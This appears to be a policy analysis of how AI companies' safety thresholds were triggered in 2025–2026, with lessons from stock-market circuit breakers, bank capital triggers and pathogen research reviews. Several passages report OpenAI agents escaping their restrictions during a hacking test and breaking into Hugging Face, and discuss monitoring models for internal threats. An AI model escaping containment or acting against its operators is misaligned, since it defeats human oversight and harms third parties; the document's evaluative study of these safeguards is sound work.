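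*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. For near misses, the state could do this by defining them by what failed instead of by the harm that followed, as American nuclear regulations do. A developer would have to report whenever a safeguard that its framework relies on was off for more than, say, a day, and include how long it was off, how much traffic went through, and how the company found out. Staff could complete the report without deciding whether the failure had been dangerous.

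## What happened when thresholds were reached

Five thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI are publicly known to have been triggered, and they are the best evidence of what a company does once its framework requires a response. Each time, the company acted without being sure that a model had the dangerous ability. In four cases, it applied safeguards because it could not rule the ability out. In the fifth, Anthropic declared a threshold met because of models it expected to build.

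### Biology in 2025, hacking in early 2026

Each of the first three firings followed a public warning from the company itself.

| Threshold | Public warning | Safeguards applied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | 24 February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 | 87 days |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | 25 February 2025, with its deep research tool | 17 July 2025, with ChatGPT agent | 142 days |
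| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | 10 December 2025, in a post on cyber resilience | 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex | 57 days |

Anthropic wrote in February 2025 that its next model would quite probably need the ASL-3 protections. When it released Opus 4 in May, it could not rule out that the model was over the threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, but it had not concluded that the model was over it. In the trial where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, Opus 4 raised scores about 2.5-fold, below the 2.8-fold cutoff Anthropic had set. A company that applied this cutoff mechanically could have released the model under ordinary safeguards.

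OpenAI acted on similar doubts. In February 2025 it described its models as on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its user, as High, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help novices in this way. Evidence of hacking ability built up faster, with OpenAI's models solving 27% of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and 76% in November. In December the company said it would plan as though each new model might reach High. Two months later it applied the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, also without proof that the model could automate an attack from start to finish.

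In all three cases, the company introduced the safeguards on the same day as the model that prompted them, so the gap between warning and response did no obvious harm. The gap would have mattered if the company had misjudged a model it released in between. OpenAI released o3 during such a gap, in April 2025, after judging it to be below High for biology, and the safety of that decision depended entirely on the evaluation.

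In its policy, Anthropic also promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if safeguards were not ready in time. It didn't need that provision for customers. But on the contractors' platforms, the filters stayed off for eleven months, and Anthropic did not know that it had any risk to reduce.

### Late edits and a disputed sentence

Eight days before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard, it dropped the requirement for security against sophisticated insiders. The change came in the version of its policy that took effect on 14 May 2025. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirements at the last minute so that it could meet the standard. He also thought the change might be larger than it looked, because outsiders did not know how many employees had enough access to count among the insiders the standard no longer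 covered.

Anthropic may be right that jailbreaks were a more likely danger than theft by an employee, but it still changed the standard at a bad time. A company learns how hard its requirements are when it has to meet them, which is also when it most wants them to be easier. If Anthropic had kept the old standard and admitted that its protections against insiders fell short, outsiders would have learned the same facts and the requirement would have stayed in place.

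OpenAI rewrote its framework on 15 April 2025, three months before it released ChatGPT agent. The new version let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. ChatGPT agent launched with its safeguards on, so the clause made no difference that summer.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required at the High level for cybersecurity. These safeguards were meant to stop the model from acting against its operators' wishes, rather than to block malicious users. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so the omission could have broken the law. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous but that it was confident it had complied. It said it had intended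 the safeguards for models that combine strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the capacity to pursue a goal alone over long periods, and that it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

OpenAI's framework had contained the ambiguous sentence for almost ten months, but nobody had much reason to argue about its meaning until a model reached High. By then, OpenAI was interpreting its own rule with a finished product waiting. It could have found the problem earlier by applying each rule to a few hypothetical models and publishing the results.

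### A month at the Critical level

OpenAI's announcement about Astra on 7 August 2026 tested a much more demanding promise. If a model reached the Critical level, the April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards for such a model. OpenAI suspended the internal work that did not meet its new rules and, as Axios reported, slowed Astra's release. This is consistent with the promise if OpenAI had specified those standards by 7 August.

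By 3 September, 27 days later, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and had released it. No other company has declared a released model to be over its highest threshold for a danger. The episode shows that OpenAI will make such a declaration and accept some delay. It also suggests that a trigger whose original wording mentioned a halt may in practice delay a company by only weeks.

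The evaluations may not have been the only influence on the decision. OpenAI had disclosed 17 days earlier that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in, and it would have been hard to argue in public that its next model's hacking ability was unremarkable. A biological threshold might be reached without a similar incident to draw attention to the risk.

### Measuring a doubling

Anthropic's automated-research threshold was harder to judge because it can be reached through the pace of progress across the whole company. Under the July 2026 wording, this happens if Anthropic finds or expects progress at twice the pace of both of two baselines. One is the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the other is the fastest pace it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much.

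Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its leading indicators, which change before finished models show an effect, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but it thought AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that the threshold had not yet been met.

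*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under the threshold of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

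Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so METR called it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, when the report's coverage of Anthropic's models ended. But Zinner points out that most of the relevant researchers, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. METR mainly objected that the public had received a firm-sounding answer when the odds were close to even.

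METR based this review on a much larger investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. The investigators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

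Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Way of estimating the speed-up | Result |
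|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

If we treat the interval in the top row as a rough probability distribution, there was about a 40% chance that the index was rising at more than double its old rate. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the interval covers only errors in each model's score. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

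Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9 and made that argument untenable. Outsiders who rely on public releases would therefore have noticed the acceleration late, if at all.

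### The same numbers, two verdicts

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and other forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which is close to 2^0.8, or 1.74. On that estimate, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.15 times its old pace without AI (2/1.74).

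The policy requires the pace of progress to have doubled by two comparisons, and these figures give a different result for each. Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before October 2025, which just meets the first requirement if no earlier period was faster. But it was progressing only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI, which falls short of the second. Cotra, who read METR's findings as showing that the threshold had been crossed, summarized it as a doubling, plausibly due to AI, of the fastest earlier pace, and left out the comparison with the pace without AI.

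Her reading is defensible because the sentence in the policy is hard to parse. The pace Anthropic would "expect" without AI could mean the pace it would have today if its researchers lost their AI tools, or a continuation of the old trend. Under the second meaning, METR's central figures would reach the threshold on both comparisons, so whether it was reached depends on which meaning applies. OpenAI ran into a similar ambiguity in February.

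A doubling could also require more than twice the research labour. In the policy's example of an 81-fold year, if computing power still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of the usual 3-fold, so researchers must make three years of progress in one. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labour, and tripling it would take 9 times the labour.

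Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times at the start, and she raises it to about 10 because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic staff who answered informal polls estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the two numbers could easily agree by coincidence. Still, if Cotra is even roughly right, AI multiplies a company's research labour several times over before this threshold fires. An early alarm would need a much lower threshold, and the one for entry-level research work that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was at about the right level.

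### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors before its first public sale of shares. In its filing of 26 October 2026, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration of AI research and development until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. At that point it had not designated any current model as meeting it. It also said it was considering a policy update to preserve human control and had no plans to let Claude design its successors without substantial human oversight, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*.

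METR published its two reviews on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic declared its most consequential threshold met, in a paragraph of a share prospectus, and removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

American law makes a company liable for misleading statements and omissions in such a document, so Anthropic had a reason unrelated to its safety framework to disclose the crossing. The three versions came so close together that the lawyers' deadlines may have influenced the timing. The news was also partly good for the share price. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the October filing to mean that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if this failed. It is much easier to tell investors that this plan is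 working than to tell them that a product could help build a new biological weapon.

There is a good argument for acting when a doubling is expected. Most measures of progress come from finished models, so by the time they show a doubling, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only in retrospect, which is a strong reason not to wait for the benchmarks again. Acting on expectations also fits the arithmetic above, since a company at 1.7 times its earlier pace and rising could honestly say that it has not doubled its pace but expects to soon.

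But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not discuss them, because Anthropic redacted material that it thought could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive. Anthropic could give METR a sealed prediction to open in a year, which would let outsiders test the forecast without helping competitors now.

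Anthropic's threshold would have been triggered months earlier under the standard that OpenAI applied to Astra in August. Anthropic could hardly have ruled out a crossing, since it wrote in its private August report that it had plausibly crossed the threshold already. The declaration came 118 days after 15 July. This delay broke no commitment, because since February the policy has applied only when Anthropic determines that it has crossed the threshold, and not when it is merely unsure.

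### What fell due

Anthropic plans five measures for this threshold. It will carry out ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will log all critical AI development inside the company and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It will assess its models' alignment systematically, and improve its attacks on its own filters until they find more jailbreaks than bounty participants do. It will also publish its findings in risk reports that outsiders review.

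Some of this work had started before November. Anthropic's automated attacker seems to meet the goal for filters, at least for biological weapons, and METR had already reviewed part of the August report. The alignment testing was behind schedule.

The plan does not call for a pause in training or a delay to a release. According to GovAI, Anthropic's obligation at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Anthropic describes these as public goals against which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments. Reaching the threshold does not set a deadline for meeting them, so the company's response cannot be judged late. In its filing, Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would report further.

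Even the compulsory outside review may not happen, because the rule requiring it applies to individual models. Anthropic's declaration was about its expected progress, and it judged that its newest model fell short of the threshold. On a literal reading, the threshold has been reached but no existing model triggers the review. Anthropic could close this gap by committing to a full review of its next risk report even if no model triggers one.

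### Restraint that no threshold required

Twice in 2026, Anthropic was more restrictive than its thresholds required. In April it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The policy in force, version 3.1, had no hacking threshold that could have required this restriction.

The danger was real but perhaps narrower than publicized. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with added safeguards, so the restriction gave software makers about two months of lead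 time.

The other case came on 30 November, twenty days after the declaration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that protections could keep up.

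None of these steps appears in Anthropic's plan for the automated-research threshold. The policy has separate commitments that apply when the company can be confident that other developers are meeting the same standards. Amodei called the November measures voluntary and unilateral, so he evidently did not think those commitments required them. The pause on releases is the step most closely tied to the written rules, because Anthropic promises to maintain its protections against known weapons, and releasing a model with filters that were too weak would break that promise. Anthropic could have kept the promise in other ways, such as a limited release.

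Few readers of Anthropic's documents would have predicted any of this a month earlier. Mowshowitz had taken the October filing to mean that Anthropic would host outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought the company was understating how much it would sacrifice for safety, and what happened in November supported that view.

It is less clear how much the delays achieve, since smaller-scale research continues while the main training waits. In a December post reacting to the essay, the AI Futures Project estimated from a model that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The announcement may matter more for the example it sets, which is one of Amodei's stated reasons for making it.

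### Did judgement or the thresholds do the work?

One can read this history as a success for judgement. Anthropic held back a model with dangerous hacking abilities although it had no threshold for hacking, and it delayed training when the threshold that had fired did not require a delay. In the four cases where a threshold for a model's abilities fired, executives acted before the tests gave a clear answer. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for about a year to move away from hard commitments. On this reading he was right, because people's judgement led to better decisions than the rules would have.

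The thresholds still influenced those decisions. Anthropic had built its filters and security controls because a threshold required them before it could sell a model like Opus 4, and it was able to adapt them when the hacking model arrived. The company says its older policy acted as a "forcing function", a deadline that makes people finish work they would otherwise put off. Its policy before 2026 also listed cyber operations as an ability to watch, without attaching a trigger. Staff were therefore testing for it long before Mythos Preview, and executives needed those results to judge the ability well.

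The closest comparison comes from August 2026. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold, and its framework treated that doubt as enough. Anthropic thought it plausible that it had doubled its pace, but its policy required a determination that it had, and it carried on. An analyst told Axios that if Anthropic continued without a pause, it would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence. The comparison proves little by itself, since the two dangers differ and Anthropic's plan would not have required a slowdown anyway, but it is consistent with the idea that the wording of a trigger affects what people do.

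Judgement has also failed. OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. A simple trigger, such as stopping any test whose containment fails, would have ended it two weeks before the main break-in. We hear about restraint mostly when a company announces it, and nobody publishes the cases where executives considered holding back and decided not to, so the public record makes judgement look better than it is.

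The evidence suggests that thresholds and judgement both mattered, in different ways. Thresholds got companies to build safeguards and run tests in advance, and companies used judgement to decide when to use them, sometimes earlier or more widely than the text required. Because the November delays rested on judgement, customers, regulators and rivals had no grounds to demand them and would have none to object if Anthropic ended them early. Amodei seems to recognise this, because he proposes putting the same principles into law, with speed limits on AI that improves itself.

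### From fired thresholds to unfired ones

The record should make an observer somewhat more hopeful about thresholds that have not fired. In all five cases, the company declared the crossing, or acted on the possibility, before it had proof. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in a row, would put the chance of the same conduct next time at 86%. This assumes that the next case is like the previous five. An assessor who thinks the past cases only partly resemble the new one can count each as a fraction w of a trial, which changes the formula to (wn + 1)/(wn + 2).

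| Weight given to each past firing | Expected chance of early action next time |
|---|---|
| 1 (fully comparable) | 86% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0 (not comparable) | 50% |

All of these figures are too favorable, because a company that kept quiet about a crossing would not appear among the five. The weight these cases deserve also depends on the threshold. They deserve fairly high weight in predicting whether Anthropic would declare a crossing of CB-2, its novel-weapons threshold, because the same executives would judge a specific model using similar tests, and the planned response extends existing filters. Wider filters would also block more legitimate biology, but a company that accepted this at first for Fable 5 would probably accept it again.

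As regards whether the filters would hold against a funded team of experts, the weight should be low.

Astra is a close comparison for OpenAI's Critical level for biology. It suggests that OpenAI would respond to reaching that level with a prompt declaration, tighter security and a delay of weeks, but it gives little reason to count on a long halt. The five firings provide very little evidence about how Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI would respond, because different people run those companies under different rules. xAI has already omitted from its final framework the draft thresholds that one of its models had exceeded.

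The faults are more likely than the successes to recur with thresholds that have never fired. Within eighteen months, five firings exposed a requirement that the company relaxed a week before it applied, a key sentence that the company and its critics read differently, a definition that gives two answers for the same data, a response with no due date, and a group of users whom the safeguards missed. None of these faults is specific to biology or hacking. They come from how companies write rules and then operate under them, so anyone assessing an unfired threshold should check for these five faults before asking whether the response would work.

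## Rarely used safeguards in other fields

AI thresholds began firing only in 2025, but stock exchanges, banks and governments have relied on rarely used safeguards for decades. The five below were seldom or never used, so people had to judge them without a long record of use. Some of the methods people used would also work for AI frameworks.

### Stock market halts

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. The exchanges responded with circuit breakers, rules that pause all trading after a steep fall so that investors can gather information instead of selling in a panic. Under the first version, from 1988, a fall of 250 points would stop trading for an hour and a fall of 400 points would stop it for two.

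Because the exchanges had set the triggers in points, a rising market made them easier to reach. In 1988, the first trigger, 250 points, was a 12% fall. The exchanges raised it to 350 points in early 1997, but when it first fired, on 27 October that year, 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%. Trading resumed after half an hour, prices kept falling, and the second trigger closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, found little evidence that a halt had been necessary. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

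| In force | Triggers | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 1997 | 250 and 400 points (at first 12% and 19%) | Never fired |
| 1997 to 1998 | 350 and 550 points (at first 5.4% and 8.5%) | Both fired on 27 October 1997, at falls of 4.5% and about 7% |
| 1998 to 2013 | 10%, 20% and 30% | Silent in the 2010 flash crash |
| Since 2013 | 7%, 13% and 20% | The lowest fired four times in March 2020 |

On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. The fall never reached the 10% needed to trigger a trading halt, but a slightly deeper fall would not have stopped trading either, because the 10% halt did not apply after 2.30 p.m. and the worst of the crash came just after that. The halt had not been triggered in twelve years, so nobody had had a reason to notice this gap. The speed of the fall was a better warning than its size. Another safeguard,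 at the Chicago futures exchange, paused one contract for five seconds because its price was falling so fast, and the market turned around soon afterwards.

Regulators then lowered the triggers, switched to the broader S&P 500 index and extended the first two halts to 3.25 p.m. Exchanges now simulate halts four times a year. In 2019 they prepared to test how they would reopen the day after a 20% fall, which has never happened under these rules. They found two hidden faults before running the test. The main exchanges planned to open in different ways, and one data system would have rejected closing prices sent during the halt.

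The 7% halt fired on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Each time, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The futures exchange, which depended on a phone call, stopped its trading by hand about a minute late, and options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades. But every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

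It is harder to say whether the halts helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they seemed to calm the market without doing harm, because prices became steadier after trading resumed. In this review, the exchanges were judging their own safeguard, with advice from large trading firms. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global industry group, also found the halts effective. Hui Chen, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told MIT Sloan that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the trigger, and he thinks the market would probably have been fine without a halt.

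Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) studied circuit breakers, which halt trading, without waiting for one to fire. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, they used a mathematical model in which investors who fear being unable to trade sell early, pushing the price towards the trigger. They then measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment between 2013 and 2020. As the model predicted, prices swung more widely and trading increased when that distance shrank.

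The MWCB Working Group rejected this "magnet effect" for the 7% and 13% triggers. It pointed out that the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. But a few near misses cannot rule out an effect that only makes a trigger more likely to fire. Chen's evidence has a weakness too, since traders would be nervous after a 6% fall with or without a circuit breaker.

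### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced its own stock market circuit breakers in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt at 5% and a closure for the day at 7%. In percentage terms, these were almost the same triggers that had fired in the United States in October 1997. Americans concluded then that their triggers were too low, and suspected that setting them so close together had encouraged selling after the first halt.

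The Chinese halts fired on their first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January. DW reports that on 7 January the fall in prices reached 7% after only one minute of trading following the 15-minute halt. The regulator withdrew the mechanism that evening. A spokesman said it had not been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). The approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders was another plausible cause. But *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* also found that the halts failed to stabilize prices and delayed the market's adjustment to news.

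The regulator could have foreseen at least part of the problem by testing the new rule on past prices. The rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015, according to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a Bank of Finland bulletin. An Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *World could face months of Chinese market aftershocks* (2016), puts the 20 halts in the last quarter of that year instead. In either period, 20 halts would be far too many for an emergency measure.

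Frequent use doesn't show whether a halt works, either. South Korea stops trading for 20 minutes after an 8% fall, and on 6 November 2026 it did so for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The S&P 500 had fallen 4.36% the day before, its largest percentage drop since April 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026). That was well short of the 7% fall that triggers a halt in the US.

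Korea also has a milder safeguard, the sidecar, which suspends computer-driven orders for five minutes. It had been triggered 43 times on the main market by late July, compared with 26 times during the 2008 crisis. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) quotes an official who thinks frequent use has weakened it and an economist who thinks overheated prices had to fall. Even after 43 uses, nobody can observe how the market would have moved on those days without the sidecar.

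Chen's method would be useful for AI frameworks because it gets information from a trigger that has not fired. An outsider could record how close each new model was to a threshold, then check whether the company behaved differently when a model was close. If the company mostly rewrites definitions or shortens its tests at those times, the threshold is encouraging evasion. Anthropic's change to its security standard eight days before the company had to meet it would be one data point. The method works much better for stocks, though, because an outside firm calculates the S&P 500 every second and trading stops automatically when the index has fallen far enough. A model's distance from a threshold is an estimate, usually made by the company that wants to release the model.

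### The bonds that watched the wrong number

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators encouraged banks to sell bonds that would absorb losses in an emergency. An additional tier 1 (AT1) bond pays interest in normal times but becomes worthless, or turns into shares, if the bank's capital ratio falls below a set level. The ratio is the bank's highest-quality capital, mainly shareholders' money, divided by its assets, with riskier assets weighted more heavily. Switzerland set its trigger at 7%. The European Union's is 5.125%, which, according to Oxford Law Blogs, is widely considered too low to help a bank recover.

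Credit Suisse ended 2022 with about 35 billion Swiss francs of this capital and 250 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 14%. It would have had to lose half of that capital to reach the trigger. But customers had withdrawn 138 billion francs of deposits in the last three months of 2022, and another run began in March 2023. On 19 March the Swiss government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy Credit Suisse.

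A run on a bank can raise its capital ratio. Suppose Credit Suisse had paid departing customers by selling loans with a risk-weighted value of 50 billion francs at full price. Its capital would have stayed at 35 billion francs, while its risk-weighted assets would have fallen from 250 billion to 200 billion. The ratio used for the trigger would therefore have risen from 14% to 17.5%, making the bank look safer during the run.

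Credit Suisse still met all its capital requirements, but its AT1 bonds became worthless because their terms contained a second, vaguer trigger called a "Viability Event". This trigger applied in particular if the government gave the bank extraordinary support. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered the bank to write off about 16.5 billion francs of AT1 bonds, relying on this clause and on an emergency ordinance that the government had amended that day (FINMA, 2023).

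About 3,000 parties challenged the decision. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled for three of the investors, finding that the write-off had no valid basis in the contracts or in law. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the court reasoned that these bonds can improve a bank's capital but not its liquidity (its ability to pay out cash). The state had helped with liquidity, so in the court's view the clause did not apply. FINMA said it would appeal. A post on Oxford Law Blogs calls the ruling overly formalistic and predicts that it will make bank supervisors even more reluctant to act early. But investors who bought the bonds had reason to rely on the written terms. The dispute arose because the precise trigger measured the wrong thing, so the write-off had to be justified under the vague one.

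The economists Charles Calomiris and Richard Herring had suggested a better gauge a decade earlier, a trigger based on a bank's share price averaged over time. On the last trading day before the rescue, investors valued Credit Suisse at about 7 billion francs, while its accounts showed shareholders' equity of 45 billion. A trigger of this kind would probably have fired months earlier. But it could also cause the event it was meant to detect, because shareholders who expect it to fire have a reason to sell.

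An assessor could check an AI threshold for the same fault by taking a realistic failure and writing down what the threshold's measurements would have shown at each stage. During Anthropic's filter gap, evaluations of its models' capabilities would have given the same results with the filters on or off. The best warning before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face was that they had already escaped their restrictions. A framework therefore needs triggers based on the condition of its safeguards as well as its models' capabilities.

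When the measured trigger failed to fire, a Swiss regulator outside the bank could use the vague one to impose a loss on investors. Most AI frameworks lack this advantage because they leave that discretion to the company, which would bear the cost of using it.

### A capital buffer that stayed at zero

The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra capital requirement that regulators can raise when lending becomes risky and lower in a downturn. In the United States it can range from zero, when risks to the financial system are moderate, to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, according to the Federal Reserve (2015). Suppose the buffer raises the requirement from 10% to 12.5% for a bank with $1 trillion of such assets. The bank must then hold $125 billion of capital instead of $100 billion. If the regulator removes the buffer in a recession, that capital can support $1.25 trillion of assets,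 so the bank can lend another $250 billion.

The Federal Reserve has never raised its countercyclical capital buffer above zero. Governor Lael Brainard cast the only vote against keeping it there in March 2019, according to regreport.info's *Fed Board votes to keep countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) at 0%* (2019). Brainard had argued that banks should build up capital while they were profitable. Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision, replied that ordinary American requirements were already high enough to serve much of the buffer's purpose.

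The Federal Reserve kept its countercyclical capital buffer at zero, and outsiders could not tell from that alone whether the danger had stayed low or officials were reluctant to act. The same is true of an AI threshold that never fires. The Federal Reserve published the framework it used to set the buffer, but the framework had no fixed level of risk at which officials had to raise the buffer.

Other countries used theirs, so the pandemic allowed a comparison.

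| Place | Buffer just before the pandemic | After the cuts of March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1%, due to rise to 2% | 0% |
| Sweden | 2.5% | 0% |
| Hong Kong | 2% | 1% |
| Switzerland | 2%, on home loans only | 0% |
| United States | 0% | 0%, with nothing to cut |

The Bank of England estimated that its cut would support up to £190 billion of business lending. This was a forecast of what banks could lend. It is difficult to measure how much of their lending in 2020 was due to the cut, because governments were also guaranteeing loans and central banks were lending cheaply. The Federal Reserve had to rely on other measures, such as temporarily relaxing a separate capital rule and encouraging banks to draw on their ordinary buffers. Banks are often reluctant to use those buffers, because investors may take it as a sign of weakness.

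There is better evidence about raising the buffer. Switzerland first did this in 2013, and Christoph Basten and Cathérine Koch compared mortgage offers that different banks made to the same customers. Banks that specialized in mortgages or had little spare capital raised their prices more than competitors did, so some lending probably moved to stronger banks. But the buffer did not seem to discourage the weaker banks from lending to risky borrowers. The policy apparently achieved only one of these two aims, which nobody could have learned from the American record.

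Comparing similar institutions would also help in judging AI safety frameworks. If two companies release models with similar abilities and only one declares that a threshold has been reached, the other should have to explain why it did not. Outside evaluators could compare the leading models by giving each the same tests within a few weeks of its release. They would have to allow for differences in how the thresholds are worded, just as anyone comparing the buffers has to allow for differences in ordinary requirements.

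Regulators have much more time than AI developers. American banks would normally get 12 months before an increase in their capital buffer requirement took effect, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps big banks’ capital buffer (CCyB) requirement at 0%* (2020). That may be fast enough for a credit boom that builds over years. OpenAI applied its safeguards for the High level of cybersecurity capability to a model 57 days after warning that its models might reach that level. A developer that waited to see how a rival's response turned out could be a generation of models late.

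### Three reviews of dangerous pathogens

In 2011 scientists in the Netherlands and the United States revealed that they had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a review. Agencies had to refer a proposal if they could reasonably expect it to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that might cause a pandemic. A committee at the Department of Health and Human Services then considered whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

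By early 2023 the committee had examined three projects. Perhaps very few scientists wanted to do such work, but the committee also saw a project only if it met a narrow definition and a funding agency chose to refer it. A pathogen met the definition only if it was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and the rules exempted work to develop vaccines or monitor diseases in nature.

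The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on such research, concluded in 2023 that the definition was too narrow. A virus that spreads extremely well can cause a terrible pandemic even if it kills only a modest share of those infected, as COVID-19 had shown. The board recommended covering pathogens with moderate transmissibility or virulence and ending the blanket exemptions. It could reach this conclusion without waiting for an accident, by comparing the definition with the kinds of research that might start a pandemic. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, also found that the department had not explained clearly enough what agencies should "reasonably" expect, so they might fail to refer a project that the committee needed to see.

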